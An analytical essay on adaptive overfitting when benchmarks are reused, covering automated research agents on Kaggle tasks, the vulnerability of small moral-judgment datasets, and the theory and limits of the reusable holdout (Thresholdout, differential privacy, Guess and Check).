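A developer who automates the selection loop resembles an AI research agent more than a community of researchers. Such an agent writes code to train a model, scores the result on validation data, revises the code and repeats this for hours or days. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests such agents on past Kaggle competitions and ranks them by private scores, because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

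*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes early results that looked worrying. Toledo and colleagues reported in 2025 that their agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked their final submissions by test score instead of validation score. Performance also got worse when the agents searched for longer, which is what one would expect if they were increasingly fitting the validation data.

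However, the figure of 9 to 13 points overstates the harm. Someone who picked the submission with the best test score would be picking it partly for its luck on the test set. Part of the difference is therefore the kind of overfitting that Fregonara and colleagues measured, and the agents' real loss was smaller.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether overfitting had caused the decline. They ran their own agent on 30 Kaggle competitions for up to 72 hours each. In the first setup, the agent scored its own candidates and could divide the data differently each time. Its average percentile rank against the human entrants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

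In the second arrangement, the researchers set aside two fixed portions of the labelled data, each a tenth of the total, and hid the answers from the agent. A separate program scored every candidate on the first portion, and the agent saw only the score. The researchers used the second portion only at the end, to choose the final submission. The average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours, so longer searches helped again.

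This comparison changed several things at once, but a further check isolated the effect of reuse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested how well the final submission would have done if they had chosen it by its score on the first portion, which the agent had been optimizing throughout the search. It would have done nearly as well as the one chosen on the untouched portion, and performance on the real test kept improving as the search went on. They conclude that unreliable scoring caused the earlier decline. Some candidates had benefited from a lucky split of the data, and programming errors had given others perfect validation scores.

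Their result is good evidence that an automated search can reuse a fixed, hidden set for three days without much harm. Selection on luck can still do harm, as when an agent keeps the candidate that had the luckiest division of the data. The searches also tried relatively few candidates, because training a model can take hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues put earlier agents at roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day on the most demanding tasks. Their own system used eight processors at once and would have managed several times that. A program that rewrites a model's instructions and rescores it on a few hundred short questions could get through thousands of candidates in the same time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

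Other evidence on automated search is mixed. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* examined 20 network designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent, so the search was trying models that resembled one another, much as models designed by people do. But Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Makarova and colleagues that found Bayesian optimisation can substantially overfit a validation set. Like a selection loop, this automated method uses the scores of past trials to decide which settings to try next.

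### How far the reassurance extends

The Kaggle evidence is weakest for small test sets. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions showed unusually large average differences between public and private scores, and four of those had limited test data. One had a public set of 90 items, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and the fourth had thousands of brain recordings from only seven people. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* does not count the five as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the differences shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable, but the noise in such small sets could hide a good deal of overfitting as well as produce differences that look like it. The paper tentatively suggests that a test set needs at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting.

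The competition with the most submissions, 35,247 attempts to predict voting outcomes, showed no large overfitting. However, the study gives the size of the competition's public test set as 249,344 in the main text and 696 in the appendix. The result is evidence that a small test set can be reused for tens of thousands of submissions without large overfitting only if the smaller number is right.

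A developer with 10,000 or more test items, a single overall score and a team of people proposing the changes can therefore put a fair amount of trust in the test's ranking of its models, and somewhat less in the exact size of a gain. No comparable record exists for a few hundred items and a program that proposes thousands of changes, and the mild results from ImageNet and Kaggle can't be assumed to apply there.

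## Are moral judgment sets more vulnerable than other benchmarks?

Some moral judgment sets probably are more vulnerable. Those most at risk are small, ask for one of two verdicts, and include many cases on which thoughtful people disagree. A large crowdsourced set of easy cases is probably about as safe as the photograph and Kaggle benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of adaptive overfitting on a moral set, so these conclusions are inferred from the composition of such sets and from results on other benchmarks.

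### Four moral datasets

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It covers justice, virtue, duty, well-being and everyday moral sense. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank to train Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments, and describe it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) present MoralChoice, a survey for language models, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Unlike the other three, *MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdicts.

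| Dataset | Size | Answer format | Source of the judgments | Test part public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples, about 38,600 of them for testing | Mostly two-way | Crowdworkers (at least 4 of 5 had to agree on three of the five tasks) and Reddit voters | Yes |
| Norm Bank | 1.67 million items, 140,540 of them for testing | Two-way or three-way | Crowdworkers, through five earlier datasets | At least in part |
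| MoralChoice | 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios | Choice of two actions | One action is plainly better in the clear cases, neither in the ambiguous ones | Yes |
| *MoReBench* | 1,000 scenarios with 23,018 criteria | Each criterion met or not met | 53 experts in moral philosophy | Half, with the other half private |

The number of clear MoralChoice scenarios differs between papers. Scherrer and colleagues report 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios, which matches the total of 1,367 in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), who used MoralChoice as a held-out test in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, also report 680 ambiguous scenarios but 587 clear ones.

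None of the four is quite a set of considered moral judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues checked that their workers agreed, which doesn't show that they had reflected. *MoReBench* comes closer, but its experts wrote criteria for good reasoning and did not decide which action was right. Two experts who graded the same responses reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This measures their agreement on whether a response met a criterion, so it doesn't show how far they would have agreed on a moral verdict.

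Anyone can download ETHICS and MoralChoice, so nobody knows how many models developers have selected using them. *MoReBench* reserves half of its scenarios, 500 in total, as a private test set to limit contamination. A private set does not prevent adaptive overfitting if developers can get scores on it as often as they like.

### The cost of careful judgment

False gains shrink as a set grows, but careful judgments take a lot of time. If five people each spent ten minutes on every case, a set of 1,000 cases would take them over 800 hours in total, and the 10,000 cases that the large study of Kaggle competitions tentatively recommended would take over 8,000. For each of the 1,000 scenarios in *MoReBench*, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and a second expert reviewed them.

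The false gain from selection shrinks considerably as the test set grows. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 independent revisions, each with a true agreement of 80%, the expected false gain is about 7 points on 200 cases, 3 points on 1,000 and 1 point on 10,000. On a set the size of the Norm Bank's test split, it would be about 0.3 points. These figures assume that the cases are independent, which is often untrue in moral datasets.

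### Families of related cases

An author who thinks of a good moral case usually writes several versions of it. In a case about a dying man, for example, his debts might be large or small, his daughter might be a child or an adult, and his nurse might have promised in writing or only nodded. A model that handles one version well is likely to handle the others well, so a developer learns less from ten versions than from ten unrelated cases.

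Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. Take a family of m cases in which the results of any two cases have correlation ρ, and let v be the variance of a single result. The number of correct answers in the family has a variance made up of m terms of size v and m(m − 1) terms of size ρv, which add up to mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With independent cases it would be just mv. A set of n cases in such families is therefore as informative as

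n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 1,000 cases in 100 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. The standard error at 80% agreement rises from 1.3 points to 2.4, and the expected false gain from picking the best of 100 revisions rises from 3.2 points to 6.1. The correlation of 0.3 is only an assumption for illustration, and a developer could estimate the real one from the models' results.

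Real moral datasets contain many such families. In the justice section of ETHICS, workers wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating someone differently, and a model gets credit only if it classifies all four correctly. The 2,704 justice examples in the ordinary test set therefore form 676 scored groups. For a model that gets 60% of groups right, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, which is large given that ETHICS has over 130,000 examples.

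The Norm Bank has even fewer distinct cases relative to its item count, because Jiang and colleagues created many items by rewording the same material. One action can appear as a statement and as a question, alone and with its background. In the portion drawn from the Moral Stories dataset, each story has a moral and an immoral action, and each action can take six forms. If every story supplies all twelve items, the 12,000 test items from this source come from only 1,000 stories. The whole test set is still far larger than a typical set of careful judgments.

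Some families have the opposite effect. For the short everyday cases in ETHICS, workers wrote one scenario in which a character does something clearly wrong and another, worded similarly, in which the character does not. A revision that is only stricter tends to gain on the first and lose on the second. Its results within a pair are then negatively correlated, so the same formula gives an effective size larger than the real one. For example, 1,000 cases in pairs with a correlation of −0.5 are as informative as 2,000 independent ones. Including such pairs in a moral holdout set can make it harder for a revision to win by luck because it is generally stricter or more lenient.

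### Two possible verdicts

Most moral test items have two possible answers, such as wrong or not wrong, so they lack the protection against overfitting that 1,000 labels seem to give ImageNet. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* recommends counting only the labels that are plausible for the hard items. For a moral dilemma, both verdicts are usually plausible.

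A third verdict adds less protection than one might hope. Part of the Norm Bank labels actions as good, bad or "discretionary" (up to the person). Jiang and colleagues found the line between good and discretionary unclear, since eating apples could be either, so they also report scores with those two labels merged.

Scoring groups of cases together may help more. If four yes-or-no answers must all be right, there are 16 possible answer patterns, and a guesser succeeds 6.3% of the time. A developer who knows that two of the four explanations are reasonable can narrow the 16 patterns to six, which is still more than the two possible answers to a single question. But grouping turns 2,704 examples into only 676 scored units. In *MoReBench*, each scenario has between 20 and 49 criteria, and how much a developer can learn from them depends on whether the developer sees the result for each criterion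 or only a total.

### Contested cases

Size and format matter for any benchmark, but people disagree about the right answer much more often in ethics than in labeling photographs of dogs. This disagreement also affects which items in the set will show a false gain.

Suppose a set has 1,000 cases. Every revision gives the accepted verdict on 800 clear cases. Thoughtful people are split on the other 200, and both the recorded verdicts and the revisions' answers on those cases are effectively coin flips. Every revision then has a true agreement rate of 90% overall and 50% on the contested cases.

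The number of contested cases that a revision gets right averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. The best of 100 independent revisions is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the average, which is almost 18 extra matches. The developer sees the following:

| | Expected score of the best revision | Agreement on fresh cases | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
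| All 1,000 cases | 91.8% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| 800 clear cases | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 200 contested cases | 58.9% | 50% | 8.9 points |

A possible error of 1.8 points matters more than its size suggests, because all of it comes from the contested cases, where people most want moral guidance. Few users need advice on whether to slow down for a pedestrian, one of the clear scenarios in MoralChoice. They are more likely to ask about a case like its ambiguous scenario in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to die.

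Reporting the contested cases separately would not solve the problem. The developer would see a rise of nearly nine points on the hardest questions and might mistake it for an important improvement. A developer who used earlier scores to build later revisions could produce an even larger false gain, since the majority-vote attack can reach about 71% on 200 contested cases with only 100 queries.

It is only a slight exaggeration to treat the recorded verdicts as coin flips when few people judge each case. Suppose 55% of suitable judges would call an action wrong and 45% would not. A majority vote among five of them will come out "not wrong" about 41% of the time, so a model that always sided with the majority of suitable judges would match the recorded verdict on only 59% of such cases. Selection that pushes the score above 59% favours models that agree with the particular five people who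 judged each case, and another five would often have reached a different verdict.

The models' answers fit the example less well. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the two options in the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, a small language model changed its verdict in 14.3% of them. After they trained it to produce better arguments, it changed its verdict in 6.6%. Selection on luck requires answers that can change for no moral reason. Some answers to contested cases evidently can, but most of these did not change.

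### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

The 100 revisions in the example were independent, but real revisions of one model give the same answer to most cases, as the evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle suggests. If any two revisions differed on only 20 of the 200 contested cases, the correlation between their results would be 0.8. The expected false gain would then fall from 8.9 points to about 4 on the contested cases and from 1.8 to 0.8 overall.

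Language models show some sign of this similarity in their moral judgments. Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models and found that most gave uncertain answers in ambiguous scenarios. Among those with clear preferences, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave very similar answers. Successive revisions of a single model are probably even more alike than models from three competing companies. However, the survey dates from 2023, and a developer who varies a model's written principles may produce more variety than one who only changes training settings.

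Clear cases also limit adaptive overfitting, and a set made up only of them would leave almost no room for it. In the test by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the untrained model called only 5 of the 587 clear MoralChoice scenarios irresolvable. But such a set can't help a developer choose between good models, since they will all do well on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS mainly around clear cases. They left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and discarded examples on which their workers disagreed. For the longer stories, taken from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They separately collected about 1,000 contested stories to test whether models could recognise disagreement. They gave these stories no correct verdict, so there is none for a developer to overfit to.

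A filter based on five people can still let through contested cases, though. If judges at large are split 55 to 45 on a case, at least four out of five will agree about 39% of the time, and about a third of those agreements will be on the minority view. The filter works well in ETHICS mainly because the workers were asked for clear-cut cases. Even there, when ten workers from India judged each short everyday test case, their majority verdict matched the recorded one only 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than moral differences.

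Large crowdsourced sets are another reason for optimism. They include ETHICS, the Norm Bank and *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS with about 78,000 examples. With tens of thousands of test items, the false gain from ordinary selection should be a fraction of a point. But a large set can still contain disputed verdicts. *JETHICS* reports agreement figures between 0.59 and 0.78 for six of its seven categories, and 0.18 for utilitarianism.

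These reasons mostly apply to the sets a careful developer would find least useful. Crowdsourced sets can be large because each verdict is quick, and filtering for consensus makes a set less vulnerable by removing the questions on which guidance is hardest to get. A set of a few hundred contested cases, each judged slowly by well-informed people, would have neither protection. Of the three reasons, only the similarity between revisions would still apply, and how much it helps depends on how the developer produces the revisions.

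### The closest thing to direct evidence

Two of these datasets come with results that bear on adaptive overfitting, though neither measures it. The first shows that researchers have selected models on a moral test set from the beginning. On four of the five ETHICS tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues tried eight combinations of training settings for each type of model, compared them on the ordinary test part, and reported the best result across all runs. They also state in their documentation that others may use the ordinary test part to choose settings.

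They had no fresh cases on which to check the winners, so the size of any overfitting gap is unknown. As a rough guide, the formula for a fixed batch predicts that the best of eight equally good, independent models will score 1.42 standard errors too high on average. That is 2.7 points for a model that gets 60% of the justice groups right, and about 0.7 points for one that gets 90% of the 3,885 everyday cases right. The true gaps were probably smaller, because the eight models shared a design and training data.

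The other result comes from Delphi. Jiang and colleagues used the Norm Bank's validation set to decide when to stop training Delphi, and reported its scores on both the validation and test sets. On questions with three possible verdicts, it scored 80.4% on the validation set and 79.6% on the test set. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 98.0% and 98.1%.

The drop of 0.8 points is compatible with mild adaptive overfitting and with none at all. Each part has nearly 100,000 three-way items, so the drop would be over four standard errors if the items were independent, but many are rewordings of one another. If each part were worth 15,000 independent items, the drop would be less than two standard errors, and luck or a slightly harder test part could explain it. Selection could also account for some of it. Jiang and colleagues tried five learning rates and two batch sizes, and choosing the best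 of ten equally good models on 15,000 items would inflate the chosen model's score on those items by about half a point. Whatever the cause, the Norm Bank is about the least vulnerable moral dataset there is, so a small gap on it is weak evidence about overfitting on a set of a few hundred considered judgments that a developer has used for a hundred rounds.

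## How does the reusable holdout work, and would it work on a small moral set?

The reusable holdout is a program that controls access to the holdout set. The developer submits a model and gets back an approximate score that depends very little on any single case in the set. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2015 that a developer who sees only such scores can reuse one set many times without overfitting to it. However, the guarantee becomes useful only with far more data than a thousand considered judgments. On a set that small, the program might still help, but the proof would not guarantee that its scores were accurate.

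In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) contrasts the method with preregistration, in which researchers fix their whole analysis before they see any data, and which he considers too restrictive for most modern data analysis. Under preregistration, the developer of a moral model would have to specify every revision in advance, which would end the selection loop.

### Answers that hardly depend on any one case

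The method borrows from differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists devised so that analysts could publish statistics about a group without exposing any member's data. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) is in O].

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.05, swapping the case of the nurse and the dying man for a different case could make any given answer at most about 5% more likely. A looser version of the definition adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side.

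An exact score fails this test for every ε. Revision C scored 83% on its 200 judgments. If we replace one case it got right with one it gets wrong, its score becomes 82.5%, so the probability of the answer "83%" falls from 1 to 0. A program that answered "80%" to every query would be perfectly private but useless. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that a private algorithm's answers are further from the model's score on the set, but that score stays closer to its true score.

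Researchers usually make a score private by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Changing one judgment moves a score on n judgments by at most 1/n, so noise with scale σ gives ε = 1/(σn). On 1,000 judgments, noise that shifts the score by an average of two percentage points gives ε = 0.05.

### Why privacy limits overfitting

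Imagine that an ε-private procedure chooses a model after consulting 1,000 judgments. Take case 17 from the set and a fresh case from the target population. Both are random draws from the same source, so they could have traded places, with the fresh case in the set and case 17 outside it. Under the privacy condition, the trade would change the probability of choosing any particular model by a factor of at most e^ε. The chosen model's chance of being right on case 17 therefore can't exceed e^ε times its chance of being right on the fresh case. The same holds for the other 999 cases, so

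expected holdout score ≤ e^ε × expected true agreement.

With ε = 0.05 and a true agreement of 80%, the average overfitting gap is at most 4.1 points. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) calls a version of this result folklore and credits it to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

The gap could be small on average but occasionally large. Dwork and colleagues proved that large gaps are also rare, with a probability of at most 6e^(−ε²n) that the chosen model's holdout score differs from its true agreement by more than ε.

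Their argument starts with a model fixed in advance, which only a small share of possible samples would badly misrepresent. Overfitting occurs when knowing which model was chosen makes it more likely that the actual sample is one of those. But if no sample makes a given model much more likely to be chosen, then by Bayes' rule, knowing which model was chosen can't make any sample much more likely. A misleading sample therefore remains unlikely, even though the choice of model depends on the sample.

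Privacy also holds under adaptive use. Anything computed from private answers alone is itself private, and the developer's next revision is such a computation. The proof therefore needs no assumption about how the developer chooses revisions. Privacy losses add up, so fifty answers with ε = 0.001 each have a combined ε of at most 0.05, even if each answer influences the next query.

Statisticians have long known that an algorithm can't overfit much if its output is stable when one data point changes. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes this connection and the difficulty of extending it to adaptive analysis. Dwork and colleagues point out that the older kinds of stability can disappear when an analyst processes the output further or runs several stable algorithms in sequence.

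Because the privacy losses add up, each answer needs more noise as the number of answers grows. If the developer wants 50 answers from 1,000 judgments with a combined ε of 0.05, each answer needs noise with a scale of 100 percentage points. A tighter bound on the combined loss, which introduces a small δ, grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but it would only about halve the noise here. A practical method has to consult the set many times while revealing very little most of the time.

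### Thresholdout, step by step

The method that Dwork and colleagues propose for this is called Thresholdout. It needs two sets of cases: a training set, which the developer can study freely, and a holdout set, which only the program can read. For a moral model, it is clearer to call them the open set and the withheld set. The developer chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, which is the number of withheld scores the program may reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* gives the procedure for each query:

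1. If the budget is zero, the program refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the model's average score on each set and adds random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it returns the open average. The budget stays the same.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the withheld average plus some noise and subtracts one from the budget.

For example, suppose the threshold is four points and the budget is ten. Revision D scores 84% on the open set and 82% on the withheld set, so the program will probably return 84%. The developer could have calculated that figure alone, and learns only that the two scores are close. Revision E scores 91% on the open set and 82% on the withheld set. The program might now return 81.4%, which reduces the budget to nine.

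The threshold needs noise because the developer controls one of the two scores being compared. If the threshold were exact, the developer could change a model's answers to the open cases one at a time until the program's response changed, then work out the withheld score from the open-case score at that point.

Queries on which the open and withheld sets agree don't count against the limit, so the total number of queries can be very large. According to the same paper, it can grow exponentially with the size of the withheld set, as long as the number of models that overfit the open set grows more slowly than the square of the withheld set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes, however, that the program leaks information about the withheld data whenever someone submits an overfitted hypothesis.

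A one-sided version of the reusable holdout uses up its budget only when the model scores better on the open set than on the withheld one. This would suit the developer of a moral model, who has little need to be warned when a revision scores better on the withheld set.

### The experiment with random labels

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* tests Thresholdout on artificial data. The training and holdout sets each have 10,000 points, and each point has 10,000 random attributes. The labels are coin flips, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%.

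An imaginary analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the labels, and keeps those whose correlations have the same sign in the training and holdout sets and are at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then builds a classifier that predicts the label by a vote of the kept attributes with the strongest training correlations, and scores it on the same holdout set.

With 500 attributes, the classifier scores over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout set, but it is right only half the time on fresh data. A rough calculation gives the same holdout accuracy. About 5% of 10,000 random attributes should pass both checks by luck, each with a correlation of about 0.015 in the holdout set. A vote among 500 of them should be right on that set with a probability of Φ(0.015 × √500), or about 63%.

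The harm in the experiment came from scoring the final classifier on the same held-out data that had helped choose its attributes. The analyst was trying to be careful, since checking each attribute on held-out data sounds like good practice. According to the paper, neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap, two standard ways of getting more use out of limited data, would have solved this problem.

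When the analyst could use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to that set. Its reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever it differs from the holdout score by less than that.

Thresholdout also has to let analysts find real patterns. In another run, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label. A vote among exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time, by the same kind of calculation. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, and its reported score was close to its accuracy on fresh data.

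These results are encouraging, but the proof does not cover them. According to the paper, the experiment used a lower threshold and tolerance than the proof requires, and a different kind of noise. The experiment had 10,000 holdout points, but by the paper's formulas, 95% confidence in 10,000 answers at that threshold would require over seven million, even with a budget of one.

### The guarantee for 1,000 judgments

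A simpler version of the guarantee shows what goes wrong on a small moral set. Over a whole run, Thresholdout has a combined ε of at most 2B/(σn), where n is the number of withheld judgments. If that is no larger than a tolerance τ, the bound for private algorithms applies, and withheld scores will probably be within τ of the truth. Setting the noise scale σ to 2τ reduces the condition to

B ≤ τ² × n.

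With a tolerance of 5 points and 1,000 withheld judgments, τ²n is 2.5, so the program can give two over-threshold answers. The chance that a model's withheld score differs from its true agreement by more than 5 points is at most 6e^(−2.5), or about 0.49. A bound that high is little help to a developer deciding whether revision F is an improvement.

| Withheld judgments | Over-threshold answers | Upper limit on the chance of a 5-point miss |
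|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | None (the formula exceeds 1) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 25 | Less than one in a billion |

The table covers only the error in the withheld score, and the noise that Thresholdout adds is worse. With a noise scale σ of 2τ, a revealed score is off by 10 points on average. Thresholdout also adds two noise terms to the threshold. The larger has a scale of 4σ, or 40 points, so the program could easily treat a 20-point gap as agreement. A margin would have to be 120 points to contain this term alone 95% of the time, and scores only run from 0 to 100. Adding judgments does not help unless the developer also lowers σ.

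However, lowering σ shrinks the budget. Setting σ to one point gives the larger noise term on the threshold a more reasonable scale of four points, but 1,000 judgments give a budget of 0.25, which is not enough for even one over-threshold answer. A budget of ten would require 40,000 judgments.

The full theorem covers every answer and every source of noise at once, and it needs even more data. For 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within 5 points of the truth, its formulas require about 5.5 million withheld judgments with a budget of one. On these figures, the developer would do better to collect a separate fresh set for each of the 100 queries, which would take about 166,000 judgments in total.

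### Tighter analyses

The early proofs gave looser bounds than necessary, and other researchers have tightened them. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gave a simpler and more general proof with the best possible rate. After that, only the constants could be improved, and they are what matter to someone with 1,000 judgments.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, combined the best available techniques to tighten the error guarantee for a method that adds bell-curve noise to every answer. The method still needed extremely large samples to do better than splitting the data and using a new piece for each query. For 100 queries on 1,000 judgments at 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of error of more than 50 points either way. Splitting the same judgments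 yields only three answers accurate to within 10 points, or one accurate to within 5, at the same confidence.

Jung and colleagues used a new proof to get tighter bounds. They imagine redrawing the dataset, after the program has given all its answers, from the datasets that could have produced those answers. If the answers are guaranteed to be accurate on the redrawn data, they must be close to the average over all such datasets, and privacy keeps that average close to the truth. In a comparison that allowed errors of up to 10 points, the new bounds beat splitting at much smaller sample sizes than earlier bounds did. The researchers say this brings the techniques "closer to practicality", and that the earlier work had little impact on practice.

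Part of the problem is that these bounds have to hold against an analyst who is trying to overfit. Rogers and colleagues tested how close to the bounds they could push the error with 5,000 data points. For the method that adds noise to every answer, their attack caused errors within a factor of 2.5 of the proven bound, even with 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the errors were far below the bound, and the gap grew with the number of queries. Thresholdout may protect a set much better than anyone has proved, or nobody may have found the best attack on it.

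The same paper proposes a more practical successor called Guess and Check. The developer guesses a score with a margin of error, such as 84% plus or minus 12 points, and the program checks it against withheld data. If the guess passes, the program confirms it and reveals nothing else. If it fails, the program gives the score on the withheld data, rounded, and requires wider margins from then on. In the paper's experiments, this improved on the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude.

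Guess and Check gives a meaningful guarantee even on a moral set. With 1,000 withheld judgments and 95% confidence, the simplest version of its rule could certify margins down to about 5 points on the first query. On the hundredth, the minimum would be about 8 points if every earlier guess had passed, or about 17 if five had failed and the program had rounded each corrected score to the nearest two points. In practice the margins must be wider, because they also have to cover the difference between the guess and the withheld score. The guarantee is precise enough to expose a badly overfitted model, but not to distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 84%.

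### Could a better algorithm remove the limit?

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and later Thomas Steinke and Ullman, found a theoretical limit on how many statistical queries any practical method can answer accurately when an adaptive analyst is free to choose them. As Dwork and colleagues report the results, any program that can answer more than about n² such queries from n data points must have a running time that grows exponentially with the number of attributes needed to describe a point. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that certain codes are hard to break.

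Dwork and colleagues describe a program that exceeds this limit and answers almost exponentially many queries, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points, which is astronomical if each point is a 100-word moral case. Thresholdout takes on an easier task. It has to correct the developer only when a model overfits the open set, so the limit applies to the number of corrections rather than the number of queries.

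For a developer with a small moral set, the constants in the guarantees become a problem long before the hardness results do. With 1,000 judgments, n² is a million queries, far more than a team of people would make. The hardness results matter more for an automated search that runs for years on one set, and they rule out a general, fast method that would let such a search continue indefinitely.

### Crowd labels on one side, considered judgments on the other

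Even a large withheld set would not be enough if the open set came from a different source. A developer with 50,000 quick verdicts from crowdworkers and 1,000 considered judgments might make the crowd verdicts the open set and withhold the considered ones. Thresholdout would then compare a model's agreement with two different kinds of judgment. A model might agree with 88% of crowd verdicts and 80% of considered judgments in the wider population without any overfitting. That eight-point gap would exceed a four-point threshold on almost every query, and a budget of ten would run out after about ten queries.

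In practice, the open set and the holdout need to come from the same distribution, although the proof doesn't strictly require it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* states that the open set only supplies candidate estimates, which could come from any other source. But the guarantee holds only until the budget runs out, and the budget lasts only if most of the estimates are close to the truth.

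Raising the threshold to 12 points would stop the budget from draining, but it would also let a lot of overfitting go unnoticed. The developer could instead subtract eight points from every crowd score before the comparison, but that works only while the difference stays at eight points. A revision that learns to imitate hasty verdicts could score higher on the crowd labels and lower on the considered judgments, which is the kind of change the developer would most want to detect.

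The straightforward solution is to split the considered judgments at random into an open part and a withheld part. The same kind of people should judge both parts under the same instructions. Related versions of a case should stay in the same part, because otherwise the two scores could agree even when the model would do worse on unrelated cases.

The developer also shouldn't train the model on the open part, because a large model could memorise 500 verdicts, and almost every query would then use up budget. The original method uses this part for training, but here it is safer to use it only for scoring and studying the model's mistakes.

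Splitting 1,000 judgments in half leaves 500 withheld, too few for the simple guarantee to be informative. The developer could still run Thresholdout without a guarantee, as the random-label experiment did, but chance differences between the two halves would sometimes exceed its threshold. For a model with a true agreement of 80%, the gap between its scores on two sets of 500 has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Even without noise in the threshold, the gap for a model chosen before any scoring would exceed a four-point limit about 11% of the time. Similar revisions would tend to exceed the limit together, so one unlucky split could use up the budget within a few rounds.

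A four-point threshold would miss much of the overfitting that ordinary selection causes, so on the small moral set the program would often confirm an inflated score as correct. On 500 open cases, the best of 100 independent revisions gains only about 4.5 points by luck, and closely related revisions gain less. The false gain in the random-label experiment was 13 points, which is much easier to catch.

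Thresholdout would protect the withheld half better than it would correct the scores the developer sees during development. If the program rarely revealed a withheld score, those 500 judgments would have little influence on which revision the developer kept. They could then provide a nearly unbiased score for the final model, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

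## Does it help to reveal less of the score?

Revealing less of the score helps considerably when the developer compares models on a single number. A developer who learns only whether each revision passed can react in fewer ways than one who sees full scores, so fewer different models could result. But with 1,000 judgments the provable margins of error are still wide, and the protection is weaker when the developer compares models on several moral criteria.

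### Counting the models that one bit allows

With full scores on 1,000 judgments, the number of models a developer might build can grow 1,001-fold each round. If the program that holds the set answers only "accept" or "reject", the number only doubles. The first round has one possible model, the second two, the third four and the twentieth 2^19. Over 20 rounds that makes at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 2^20 − 1

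possible models, or about a million. As with full scores, the guarantee for models fixed in advance can cover all of them at once. For 95% confidence that every score is within 5 points of the truth, it requires

n = ln(2 × 2^20 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 17.55 / 0.005 ≈ 3,510 judgments.

If the program may accept at most three revisions, the number of possible models falls much further. Each model then corresponds to the current round plus up to three earlier rounds that ended in acceptance, which means choosing one to four of the 20 rounds. There are 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,195 ways to do this, so the requirement becomes ln(2 × 6,195 / 0.05) / 0.005, or about 2,480 judgments.

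The table compares these figures with those for other kinds of feedback over 20 rounds. The last column gives the margin of error that the same formula guarantees for 1,000 judgments.

| What the developer learns | Judgments for 5-point accuracy | Margin with 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 models exist | 1,340 | 5.8 points |
| Accept or reject, at most three acceptances | 2,480 | 7.9 points |
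| Accept or reject, no limit | 3,510 | 9.4 points |
| At most three acceptances, each with a score rounded to 5 points | 4,260 | 10.3 points |
| A full score every round | 43,500 | 27 points |

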